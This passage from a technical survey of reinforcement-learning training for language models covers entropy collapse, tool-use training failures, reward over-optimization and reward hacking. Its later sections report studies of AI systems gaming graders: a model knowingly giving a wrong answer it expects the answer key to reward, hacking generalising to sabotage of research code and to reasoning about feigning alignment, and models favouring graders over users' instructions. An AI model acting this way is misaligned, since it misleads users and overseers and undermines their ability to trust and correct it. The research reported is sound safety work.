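However, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 on that task let the run collapse at around step 700. The experiments also trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

The findings of Cui and colleagues and of YSS and colleagues are compatible because they concern different failures. Accuracy levelled off in the runs with falling entropy and crashed in the runs with rising entropy. Stagnation usually goes with too little entropy and sudden collapse often goes with too much, although Verma's bug-fixing run broke down with entropy near zero.

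The training settings help determine whether entropy rises or falls. Cui and colleagues clipped importance ratios at 1.2, so a token with a probability of 0.01 stopped gaining once it reached 0.012. YSS and colleagues set the limit at 10, so the same token could reach 0.1 in one batch. The higher limit lets rare tokens in correct rollouts, which raise entropy most, grow much faster. Loose clipping can't be the whole explanation, though, because entropy still fell to about 0.07 when Jin and colleagues removed clipping altogether.

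A single run can also go through both stages. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), small Llama and Qwen models learned household, shopping and search tasks, and entropy often surged after the reward plateaued. On the shopping task, the Llama model's reward dropped abruptly after the surge. Entropy may surge because the reward no longer strongly favors likely tokens once learning stalls, so little keeps entropy from rising.

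### Ways to control entropy

Jin and colleagues tried most of the common controls on the same model, which they trained only on mathematics. *Pass@64* is the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, so it rises with variety as well as accuracy.

| Training method | Entropy | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics pass@64 | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% | 3.6% |
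| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| No negative advantages | 0.01 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 10.9% |
| No positive advantages | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 3.6% |
| Adjustable weight on positive advantages | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |

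The controls raised pass@64 in mathematics but hardly changed average accuracy. In coding, they cut accuracy by more than a third. The models could still write correct programs, since their coding pass@64 stayed close to GRPO's, but they did so less reliably. This is probably because spreading out the probabilities makes wrong tokens more common, and a single one can break a program.

**Entropy bonuses** add α · H to the objective, where H is entropy and α is the bonus's weight. Cui and colleagues found that α = 0.001 had little effect and α = 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but the model did no better than with other methods.

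*PAEC* (2026) points out that a uniform entropy bonus can move probability onto unlikely tokens. Suppose a policy is certain of its next token and shifts 1% of the probability elsewhere. Giving all of it to one sensible alternative raises entropy to 0.06, but spreading it over 150,000 junk tokens raises entropy to 0.18. The bonus is therefore larger for the junk tokens, and a 10,000-token answer would contain about 100 of them. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also found that a uniform bonus raised entropy without a matching gain in accuracy.

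The adaptive bonus in the table avoids guessing α. It raises α when entropy is below a target and lowers it when entropy is above the target.

**A higher upper clipping limit**, which DAPO made popular, gives rare tokens slightly more room to rise without affecting common ones. The usual limit of 1.2 stops a rare token after a tiny rise, but it already lets a token with probability 0.9 reach 1. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed that removing the upper limit raises entropy and removing the lower limit reduces it. But a clipping limit doesn't set a target for entropy, so entropy can keep climbing. In tests by Cui and colleagues, a limit of 1.28 helped early on, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined.

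**Limits on high-covariance tokens** act on the few tokens that lower entropy most. At the start of training a 7-billion-parameter model, covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues' *Clip-Cov* picks a random 0.02% of tokens from those with high covariance and drops their gradients. Their *KL-Cov* keeps the gradients but penalizes shifts in the highest-covariance tokens' probabilities away from those of the policy that generated the rollouts.

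On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO averaged 45.8% over seven mathematics benchmarks, while Clip-Cov averaged 50.3% and KL-Cov 52.2%. The gains were only about two points on the 7-billion-parameter model, and when Jin and colleagues tested a model of that size, neither method beat GRPO's average accuracy. They also tried randomly dropping a few tokens with positive advantages, and this did about as well as Clip-Cov on average accuracy. Choosing tokens by covariance may therefore matter less than weakening some positive updates.

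Clip-Cov doesn't guarantee stability either. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every rollout then failed, which left little reward signal to help the model recover.

**Reweighting positive advantages** builds on the two most extreme results in the table. Jin and colleagues found that training without negative advantages nearly eliminated entropy, while training without positive ones raised it to 0.88. Both changes lowered accuracy in mathematics. Their method reduces the weight on positive advantages when entropy is below a target and raises it when entropy is above it. It had the best average accuracy in mathematics, but by less than a point.

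**The KL penalty** preserves some of the reference model's variety, but also its mistakes. Cui and colleagues found that it kept entropy steady but reduced accuracy.

**Resetting the reference** to the current policy from time to time, as R1-Zero's training did, reduces the divergence penalty. If the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.1 and the policy has raised it to 0.4, that answer adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the divergence each time the policy gives it. Just after a reset it adds nothing, so the policy can move further. But a reset can't bring back variety that the policy has already lost, because the narrower policy becomes the new reference. ProRL, a recipe for long runs, combined resets with DAPO's techniques and kept improving both its single-answer accuracy and its pass@16, according to the blog post *rlvr entropy collapse* (2025). Because ProRL used the methods together,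 its results don't show how much the resets contributed.

### When low entropy is a good sign

A model that has learned to solve a problem should be more certain of its answer. In the example with algebra and geometry, much of the lost entropy came from making fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate this kind of loss from the harmful kind with an exact formula, in which p is the chance of success:

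H(answer) = H(right or wrong) + p · H(answer, if right) + (1 − p) · H(answer, if wrong)

Over the three updates in the example, uncertainty about whether the answer would be right fell from 0.61 to 0.30, which more than accounts for the total fall in entropy of 0.27. Variety among the correct answers also shrank, but less. One measure of this variety is the effective number of solutions, e raised to the entropy of the correct answers, which is 2 if the policy uses both correct answers equally and 1 if it uses only one. This number fell from 1.82 to 1.66.

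Real models also tend to be less certain when they are wrong. At the end of each of the 12 training runs that Yu and colleagues compared, average token entropy was higher in failed rollouts than in successful ones. A bonus that raises entropy everywhere may therefore mostly preserve errors. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which researchers minimized entropy and performance improved.

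Low entropy is much worse when the model is confidently wrong, because rollouts that all make the same mistake provide no signal to correct it. The problem can start before RL. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that the longer a model had trained to imitate worked solutions before RL, the more severely its entropy collapsed during GRPO. A model that had trained longer could still solve most of the same problems, but it produced correct solutions less often.

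An engineer therefore can't tell from entropy alone whether a run is healthy. Entropy also misses cases where the model's reasoning varies but doesn't depend on the prompt. Counting distinct correct strategies is more informative, though it takes far more work than logging entropy. When Yu and colleagues did this, every trained model with enough data had lost some variety among its correct solutions. Models that kept more variety tended to have higher pass@64, but Yu and colleagues call that link exploratory, and each run used only one seed.

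## Why do runs with tools and many steps fail in their own ways?

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading the results. The model writes only some of the text in its rollout, which also includes the tool output. The trainer normally skips this output when computing the update, but everything the model writes after a tool call depends on what the tool returned.

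Agent rollouts are also longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an answer to a competition mathematics problem takes one turn and 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, while a software repair task takes 20 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Some tasks run for hours, which adds to policy lag. The reward usually arrives only at the end, so when a run fails, GRPO penalizes a wrong command at turn 3 and the dozens of sensible commands after it equally. The trainer can't easily go back to turn 3 and try something else, because a website the agent used may have changed.

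One bad turn can also ruin the rest of a rollout. *SimpleTIR* (2025) calls a turn "void" if it contains neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer, often because the model sampled the end-of-turn token too early. The rollout then usually fails, and GRPO penalizes the earlier good turns. SimpleTIR leaves rollouts with void turns out of the update. Clipping importance ratios and discarding unlikely rollouts did not fix the problem.

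### How good tool calls get penalized

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when the penalties on tool calls outweigh the rewards. Suppose a group has two rollouts. In one, the model calls a tool once and then answers correctly, taking two turns. In the other, the first call fails, and the model retries twice and then answers incorrectly, taking four turns. The paper uses a common version of GRPO that balances advantages over turns, so each turn gets +1.41 in the correct rollout and −0.71 in the wrong one. If all the calls are equally long, their advantages add up to 1.41 − 3 × 0.71, or about −0.7. The net effect is to make tool calls less likely, even if the retries were sensible and the mistake came later.

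In general, the total is negative whenever wrong rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones, even if most rollouts are correct. Models tend to retry after a failed call, and all four models tested retried more often in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. Averaging over all tokens at once, which DAPO does to remove GRPO's length bias, makes the problem worse because it gives longer rollouts more weight. This averaging turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

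The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose, then fell below that of a model working without tools. The model kept calling tools about as often, but fewer calls ran successfully, so it had mainly become worse at writing them. The paper's remedy raises the advantages of tool-call tokens just enough that their average for each prompt isn't negative. It also compares rollouts with and without tools and keeps training on calls from earlier correct rollouts. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.61 percentage points for this model and 4.61 for a smaller one.

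### When correct answers become less likely

Search-R1 is a recipe for training language models to answer questions with a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to train four Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, allowing at most three turns. With GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 training steps.

In the run they examined most closely, the probability of correct rollouts had been falling long before the collapse, even while the reward rose. Both can happen at once because a question has many possible correct rollouts. The policy can answer correctly more often while giving each particular rollout a lower probability. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already found this effect in GRPO without tools and named it *lazy likelihood displacement*.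 With tools, it builds up like this:

1. The model learns to search well before it learns to answer well. By step 140, about 60% of wrong rollouts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct rollout.
2. GRPO penalizes every token the model wrote in a wrong rollout, including the good search. If all the rollouts began with the same query, these penalties would cancel against the rewards for correct rollouts, because a group's advantages sum to zero.
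3. In practice the queries differ, and the policy gives wrong rollouts lower probabilities than correct ones. Because unlikely tokens get larger updates, the penalties can outweigh the rewards.
4. The network represents good searches in correct and wrong rollouts in similar ways, so pushing one down also pushes the other down. Both become less likely, which makes the next updates larger.

Tool output adds to the problem. Search results don't resemble the model's own writing, and with each extra round of searching, the model assigned lower probabilities to its own responses.

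The decline was slow from step 60 to step 120, then accelerated until the gradient exploded. Deng and colleagues measured the effect of single updates by taking questions with both correct and wrong rollouts, applying one GRPO update for each question, and resetting the weights every time. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct rollouts less likely for more than half of the questions.

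Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update lowers the total probability of one of the model's messages, and applies it only to the tokens whose probability fell. The penalty applies to rollouts with positive or zero advantages. With a weight of 0.01, it only delayed a collapse from about step 200 to step 220, but with a weight of 0.2 the run stayed stable.

Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 35.0% to 48.0%, a relative gain of 37.1%. The 3-billion-parameter base model rose from 31.2% to 36.0%, or to 44.0% with a version that encourages more searching. The paper reports a relative gain of 45.2% for that version, but a rise from 31.2% to 44.0% is a gain of 41%. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before collapse, so they don't inflate the gains.

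LLDS's success supports the explanation but doesn't prove every step of it, since a limit on falling probabilities could also prevent other kinds of collapse. PPO was more stable than GRPO on the same task, which also fits the explanation, because a critic can in principle distinguish a good search from a later mistake.

### When the tool-call format breaks

A tool call has to follow a strict format. Special control tokens mark where the call begins and ends, and where the model's turn ends. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, a 2026 study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Hao, Jin and colleagues found that RL can make these tokens far too likely. They trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model uses several tools to handle a user's requests. A rollout earned a reward only if the whole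 exchange was right.

In the Qwen2.5 run, stray tool-call markers first appeared in ordinary replies. Later, most outputs contained only the marker that opens a tool call and the marker that ends the turn.

The collapsed model seems to have kept its tool-use skill. On ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, it scored 0% in the format used for training, down from 31.6% before training. In ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75%, compared with 26.0% before. But this shows only that the model kept the simple skills it already had. It scored zero on the multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's format both before and after training, so there was no multi-step skill to preserve.

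Hao and colleagues then tried several ways of adding correct examples. The table gives average scores on BFCL-V3 at the end of training. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the text of a correct solution.

| Training method | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 1.5% |
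| Imitation first, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0% |
| GRPO with a correct solution as one of eight rollouts | 1.5% | 0% |
| GRPO with hints for two of eight rollouts | 0% | 0.75% |
| GRPO alternating with imitation on failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.25% |
| The same, plus written critiques of the model's attempts | 25.75% | 19.5% |

Only the two alternating methods worked on both models. They use imitation on tasks where every rollout failed and GRPO therefore has no signal. Imitation also directly raises the probability of a properly formed tool call. Putting correct solutions into GRPO's own groups didn't work, probably because the policy had not written them and the updates moved it too far. The researchers think Qwen3 collapsed after imitation because the RL prompts contained an empty reasoning section that the imitation examples lacked.

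The examples also made the models depend more on one format. In ACEBench's own format, Qwen2.5 scored 8.75% and 12.0% after training with the two alternating methods, down from 26.0% before training. Stabilizing performance on the training format therefore reduced some ability elsewhere, at least for models this small.

### Reasoning that ignores the prompt

An agent can also write properly formed, varied text that has little to do with its task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this *template collapse*. Entropy can't detect it, because entropy measures how much the reasoning varies for one prompt and not whether it changes from one prompt to another. The researchers separate the two with a standard identity:

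H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z)

Here X is the prompt (including the exchange so far) and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variation in reasoning. The conditional entropy H(Z | X) is the variation that remains when the prompt is fixed, and the mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much information the reasoning gives about the prompt.

Suppose there are two equally common puzzles. For the first, the policy writes "push the box left" or "the target is on the left", each half the time. For the second, it writes the same two sentences with "right" instead of "left". There are four equally likely texts, so H(Z) is log 4, or 1.39. Two of them are possible for each puzzle, so H(Z | X) is log 2, or 0.69, and the mutual information is also 0.69. After template collapse, the policy answers both puzzles with "I should plan carefully" or "let me think about the boxes", each half the time. H(Z | X)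 is still 0.69, but H(Z) has fallen to 0.69 as well, so the mutual information is zero.

There are too many possible reasoning texts to calculate this exactly. Wang and colleagues instead compute how likely the model is to write each piece of reasoning given each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, the prompt it was written for should usually give the highest probability. With 64 prompts, random guessing would pick the right one 1.6% of the time.

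In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, this measure fell before performance did. Across runs with different settings, its best version had a useful but modest rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. The measure's correlation with success may be weaker in ordinary training, because some of the runs also differed in how strongly they applied the researchers' remedy, which improves both mutual information and success.

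The researchers attribute this to prompts that provide too little signal. If all the rollouts for a prompt earn similar rewards, the part of the gradient that comes from the reward is small. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus stay just as strong, and neither depends on whether the reasoning suits the prompt. To test this, they ranked prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by how much each prompt's rewards varied, and trained a separate model on each quarter. From the most varied quarter to the least, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7%, and 11.0%.

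The remedy ranks prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total. If four prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, it keeps the first two. DAPO's dynamic sampling would keep all four, since it drops only groups whose rewards are identical. With PPO, filtering raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. In a separate test, steps took 26% to 41% less time because the trainer processed fewer rollouts.

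Filtering works poorly when all prompts have similar reward variances. With GRPO on FrozenLake, a navigation game, filtering lowered performance by 5 percentage points in one setting. It also stops helping when chance largely decides the outcome, because the rewards then vary for reasons unrelated to the model's choices.

### Trouble that averages hide

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes another failure that ordinary dashboards don't show. As training goes on, agents receive more tool output, and after that output they often generate tokens that have low probability under the reference policy. The ratio of the current policy's probability to the reference policy's can then become very large, and the variance of the update grows with the square of that ratio.

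Suppose 99% of tokens have a ratio of 1, and the other 1%, all after tool calls, have a ratio of 10. The average ratio is only 1.09, but the average squared ratio is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so the variance of the gradient estimate roughly doubles.

Microsoft therefore tracks text before and after tool calls separately. It records the 95th percentile of the absolute log ratio, which only 5% of tokens exceed. In its test, this figure stayed stable or fell in text-only contexts but rose steadily after tool calls, while the average loss, reward and entropy looked normal. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed this rise.

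The test was small and short, and the post gives no figures for the large production runs where the problem first appeared. Large ratios after tool calls may have more than one cause. *RTPO* (2026) traces instability in multi-turn tool use to a mismatch between how the system generates rollouts and how it trains on them. Still, tracking the two kinds of text separately adds little overhead and could reveal a problem early, whatever its cause.

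### Does a longer task have to be less stable?

All of these failures can occur in fairly short tasks. Search-R1 collapsed with at most three turns, and the games in *RAGEN-2* had at most five. Most of these failures arise because a single final reward has to train many different actions, often in situations that the model's earlier training didn't cover. Longer tasks tend to make the problem worse.

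But a long rollout may also result from failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated errors can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. *LexiHorizon* (2026) warns that a limited context can also cause problems by cutting off a search before the agent answers, so the policy gets no feedback on its result. The paper's system allows a longer context and keeps only recent tool outputs in full.

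Theory gives some reason to expect long tasks to be harder. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance of the final reward can grow exponentially with the number of steps, though this can't hold for a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0, whose variance never exceeds 0.25. Gradient noise can still grow, but at most in proportion to the number of tokens under the bound from Wei and colleagues. Zhang also notes that there is no universal rule for calculating the variance from length alone.

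*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that giving a reward only at the end doesn't inherently require much more data than rewarding every step, provided the data cover the situations that matter. The amount of data needed can still grow as a power of the length. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives such an increase for learning to check a chain of reasoning, with 6.7 times as many examples needed for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

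The main difficulty is meeting the coverage condition. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes 36% of 20-step tasks but only 0.6% of 100-step tasks. A group of 16 rollouts on the longer task would have about a 9% chance of containing any success. The success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps, but how fast it falls depends on the agent's reliability at each step. At 99% per step, the agent would complete 37% of the 100-step tasks.

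So longer tasks are harder to learn from in principle, but no result here shows that training on them must become unstable. Developers can first make the agent reliable on shorter tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026) starts with a small limit on tool use and raises it to 75 turns as the policy improves, because early rollouts with the full limit often continued long after the agent had gone wrong. *KLong* (2026) raises its time limit in the same way, from two hours to four and then six.

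## What happens when the score rises but the work gets worse?

The remedies for noise, lag and rounding errors all help a policy earn more reward, but this improves the work only if the reward measures the work well. If it doesn't, the result can be reward hacking. With a learned reward model, quality often rises at first, then falls as the score keeps climbing, which researchers also call *over-optimization*.

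In a numerical collapse, the optimizer follows a wrong gradient, and the falling reward makes the problem visible. In reward hacking, the optimizer works properly but maximizes the wrong target.

### How a bad answer earns a good score

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and the checker runs it on three lists that the model can read. A program that stores the three expected outputs passes, and so does one that can sort any list, so both get the same advantage. If the program with stored outputs is more common at the start, it crowds out the one that sorts, just as algebra crowded out geometry in the earlier example.

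Answer keys can also be wrong. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 worked out that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the key would still reward it. The model's reasoning correctly noted that an honest answer would score worse, and in such cases it sometimes gives the answer it expects to score higher. This is an anecdote, but the incentive is easy to calculate. If 5% of the keys in a dataset are wrong, a policy that always answers correctly scores 95%, five points less than one that always matches the key.

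A reward model fails differently, because it learns from a limited set of human comparisons and then has to score answers unlike any in that set. If people preferred the longer answer in every comparison, the model may reward length itself, and the policy then produces longer and longer answers. OpenAI's researchers saw policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

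### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimize a policy against a flawed reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, instead. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a policy with PPO to maximize a proxy's score, and scored its answers with the gold model as well.

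The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy before RL, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

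With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 3.1 |
| 55 | about 3,000 | about 0 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 3. The reward therefore peaks at about 5, when d = e³, or about 20. It returns to zero when log d = α/β = 4, at a d of about 55, where the policy is no better than it was before training.

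Larger proxies had a lower β and nearly the same α. In the example, cutting β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 to 55 and raises the reward there from 5 to about 11, so a modest improvement in the reward model can produce a large gain.

More training data for the proxy also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

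The curve was fitted to data, not derived from theory, and it can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The evidence is stronger for a similar curve, R = d(α − βd), which describes *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and that the curves might fail for models that can.

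### What later work added

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Gao's formula had half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. So the rise and fall is well supported, but the evidence for the formula's logarithm is weaker. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

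Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

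Either training or data can limit the gain in true reward. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy kept within a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the data limit the gain to about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

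Preference data has steeply diminishing returns. If pM is 1,000, the data can support a gain of about 3.9σ, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 7.6 has no benefit. With a thousand times as much data, the limit rises to only about 5.4σ and the useful divergence to 14.5.

To test the formula, the researchers collected up to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. A curve proportional to √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, they optimized by picking or reweighting sampled answers rather than through a long RL run. The proof also assumes that the comparisons were chosen in advance, without knowledge of the answers' rewards, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory that keeps collecting judgments on its policy's latest answers.

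### A small length penalty that ruined a model

Reward hacking and collapse can overlap. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared ways of adding answer length to the reward so that a reasoning model would use fewer tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO for 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt. All eight runs in which the penalty on wrong answers varied continuously with length collapsed, as did one of two runs that only gave a bonus for short correct answers.

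| Reward for length | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| None (after 1,000 steps) | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, one seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Same bonus, another seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| Bonus, plus wrong-answer penalty of weight 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| Bonus, plus wrong-answer penalty of weight 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |
| One penalty on all long answers | 68.0% | 561 |
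| Adaptive bonus (ACOER) | 88.4% | 2,134 |

A length penalty with a weight of 0.01 does as much damage as one with a weight of 0.10 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A group of wrong answers normally has no effect, but the penalty makes their rewards differ slightly. If a group has two wrong answers, of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong. The harm comes from making a full-sized update for such a trivial difference. Reducing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the weight cancels in the division. Lee and colleagues' formula gives advantages of ±1 for any two different lengths, although they write that the advantages become infinite as the lengths converge. Dr. GRPO omits the division and would keep these updates tiny, but the study didn't test it.

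The policy ended up worse than it started even by the flawed score. In the run with one penalty on all long answers, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.3 times the answer's length as a fraction of 8,192 tokens. By that formula, the averages on MATH-500 were roughly 0.69 before training, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at the end. The policy first found a better balance of accuracy and length and then overshot it, because GRPO's division had changed the effective penalty per token.

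Some runs combined a bonus with a separate penalty for wrong answers. The formula printed for them has the opposite sign from the description and would favor longer wrong answers, so those runs are harder to interpret. The run that applied one penalty to all long answers doesn't have this ambiguity, and it also collapsed. All the results come from one small model.

Even in the run that Lee and colleagues count as stable, accuracy barely changed on MATH-500 but fell sharply on two harder sets of competition problems, from 30% to 10% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench. Their method, ACOER, gives a bonus only to correct answers and measures length against a running average of recent correct answers. It also cuts the weight of the bonus by 5% whenever accuracy has dropped by two points or more, and otherwise raises it by 2%. ACOER kept accuracy on both harder tests at or above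 its starting level while using 33% to 46% fewer tokens, but accuracy still fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of the MATH-500 difficulty scale.

### When hacking spreads to other behavior

A policy uses the same weights for different tasks, so learning a hack on one kind of task can change what the model does on others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack coding tasks, then trained it with RL on environments from Anthropic's training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to hack, and at about the same time it got worse on tests unrelated to passing code checks. When asked to work on the code for the study itself, it tried to sabotage that work in 12% of cases. In half of its answers to simple questions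 about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be better aligned than it was.

Ordinary RLHF later fixed the model's behavior in chat, but much of the misbehavior remained in agent tasks. The study shows that this can happen in realistic environments. It doesn't show how often it happens in normal training, because the researchers taught the model about the hacks and picked tasks that were vulnerable to them.

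A related worry is that RL teaches a model to do whatever the grader wants, on any task. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behavior, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarizes joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favor the grader's preferences over users' instructions as RL progressed. Researchers took checkpoints from different stages of RL, trained each on invented documents describing what the grader liked and what another authority liked, and measured whose preferences the model followed.

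The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find it. That result isn't conclusive, because it comes from one course project and the two sets of models probably had very different amounts and kinds of RL. Task diversity may also matter. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, a blog post, reasoning about the reward can start out very rare and still take over if the training tasks are diverse enough. One plausible reason is that working out what the grader rewards helps a little on every task, while a trick for fooling a particular test helps on only one.

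Arguments like these have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced *trait selection decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it across several RL pipelines. They want to find the pressure that spreads a bad trait so that developers can remove it.

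The simplest calculation of this kind is the one biologists use for natural selection. If training multiplies each rollout's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, the share τ of rollouts with some trait changes at each update by about

Δτ ≈ η · τ(1 − τ) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose rollouts that use a certain hack pass 90% of the time, others pass 50% of the time, and η is 0.1. The next update raises the share of rollouts using the hack by 0.08 percentage points when that share is 2%, and by 1 point when it is 50%. A hack that starts in one rollout out of 10,000 reaches about 4% of rollouts after 150 updates, 50% after 230 and 94% after 300, provided the pass rates stay the same and the sampler draws the hack often enough early on for training to reinforce it. A long stretch of training with no visible hacking is therefore weak evidence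 that a run is safe.

The formula compares averages, so a trait can spread just because it tends to accompany success, which is one way the language of a model's reasoning might drift. The formula also leaves out the effects of shared weights, which made the hacking in Anthropic's study spread to other tasks.

### Can a reward be safe to optimize?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. This condition is very strict. As Aouad and colleagues summarize the theorem, any nontrivial unhackable pair of rewards must rank all policies in the same order. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same average.

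A proxy can fail this condition even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose there are three possible answers:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |

A policy that gives the good answer 70% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time averages 0.7 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always gives the mediocre answer averages 0.8 on the proxy but only 0.5 on the true reward. Switching to the second policy is a hack because it raises the proxy score while lowering the true reward, even though the proxy ranks the answers correctly. To rule this out, the differences between the answers' proxy scores would also have to match the differences in their true rewards, up to an overall scale.

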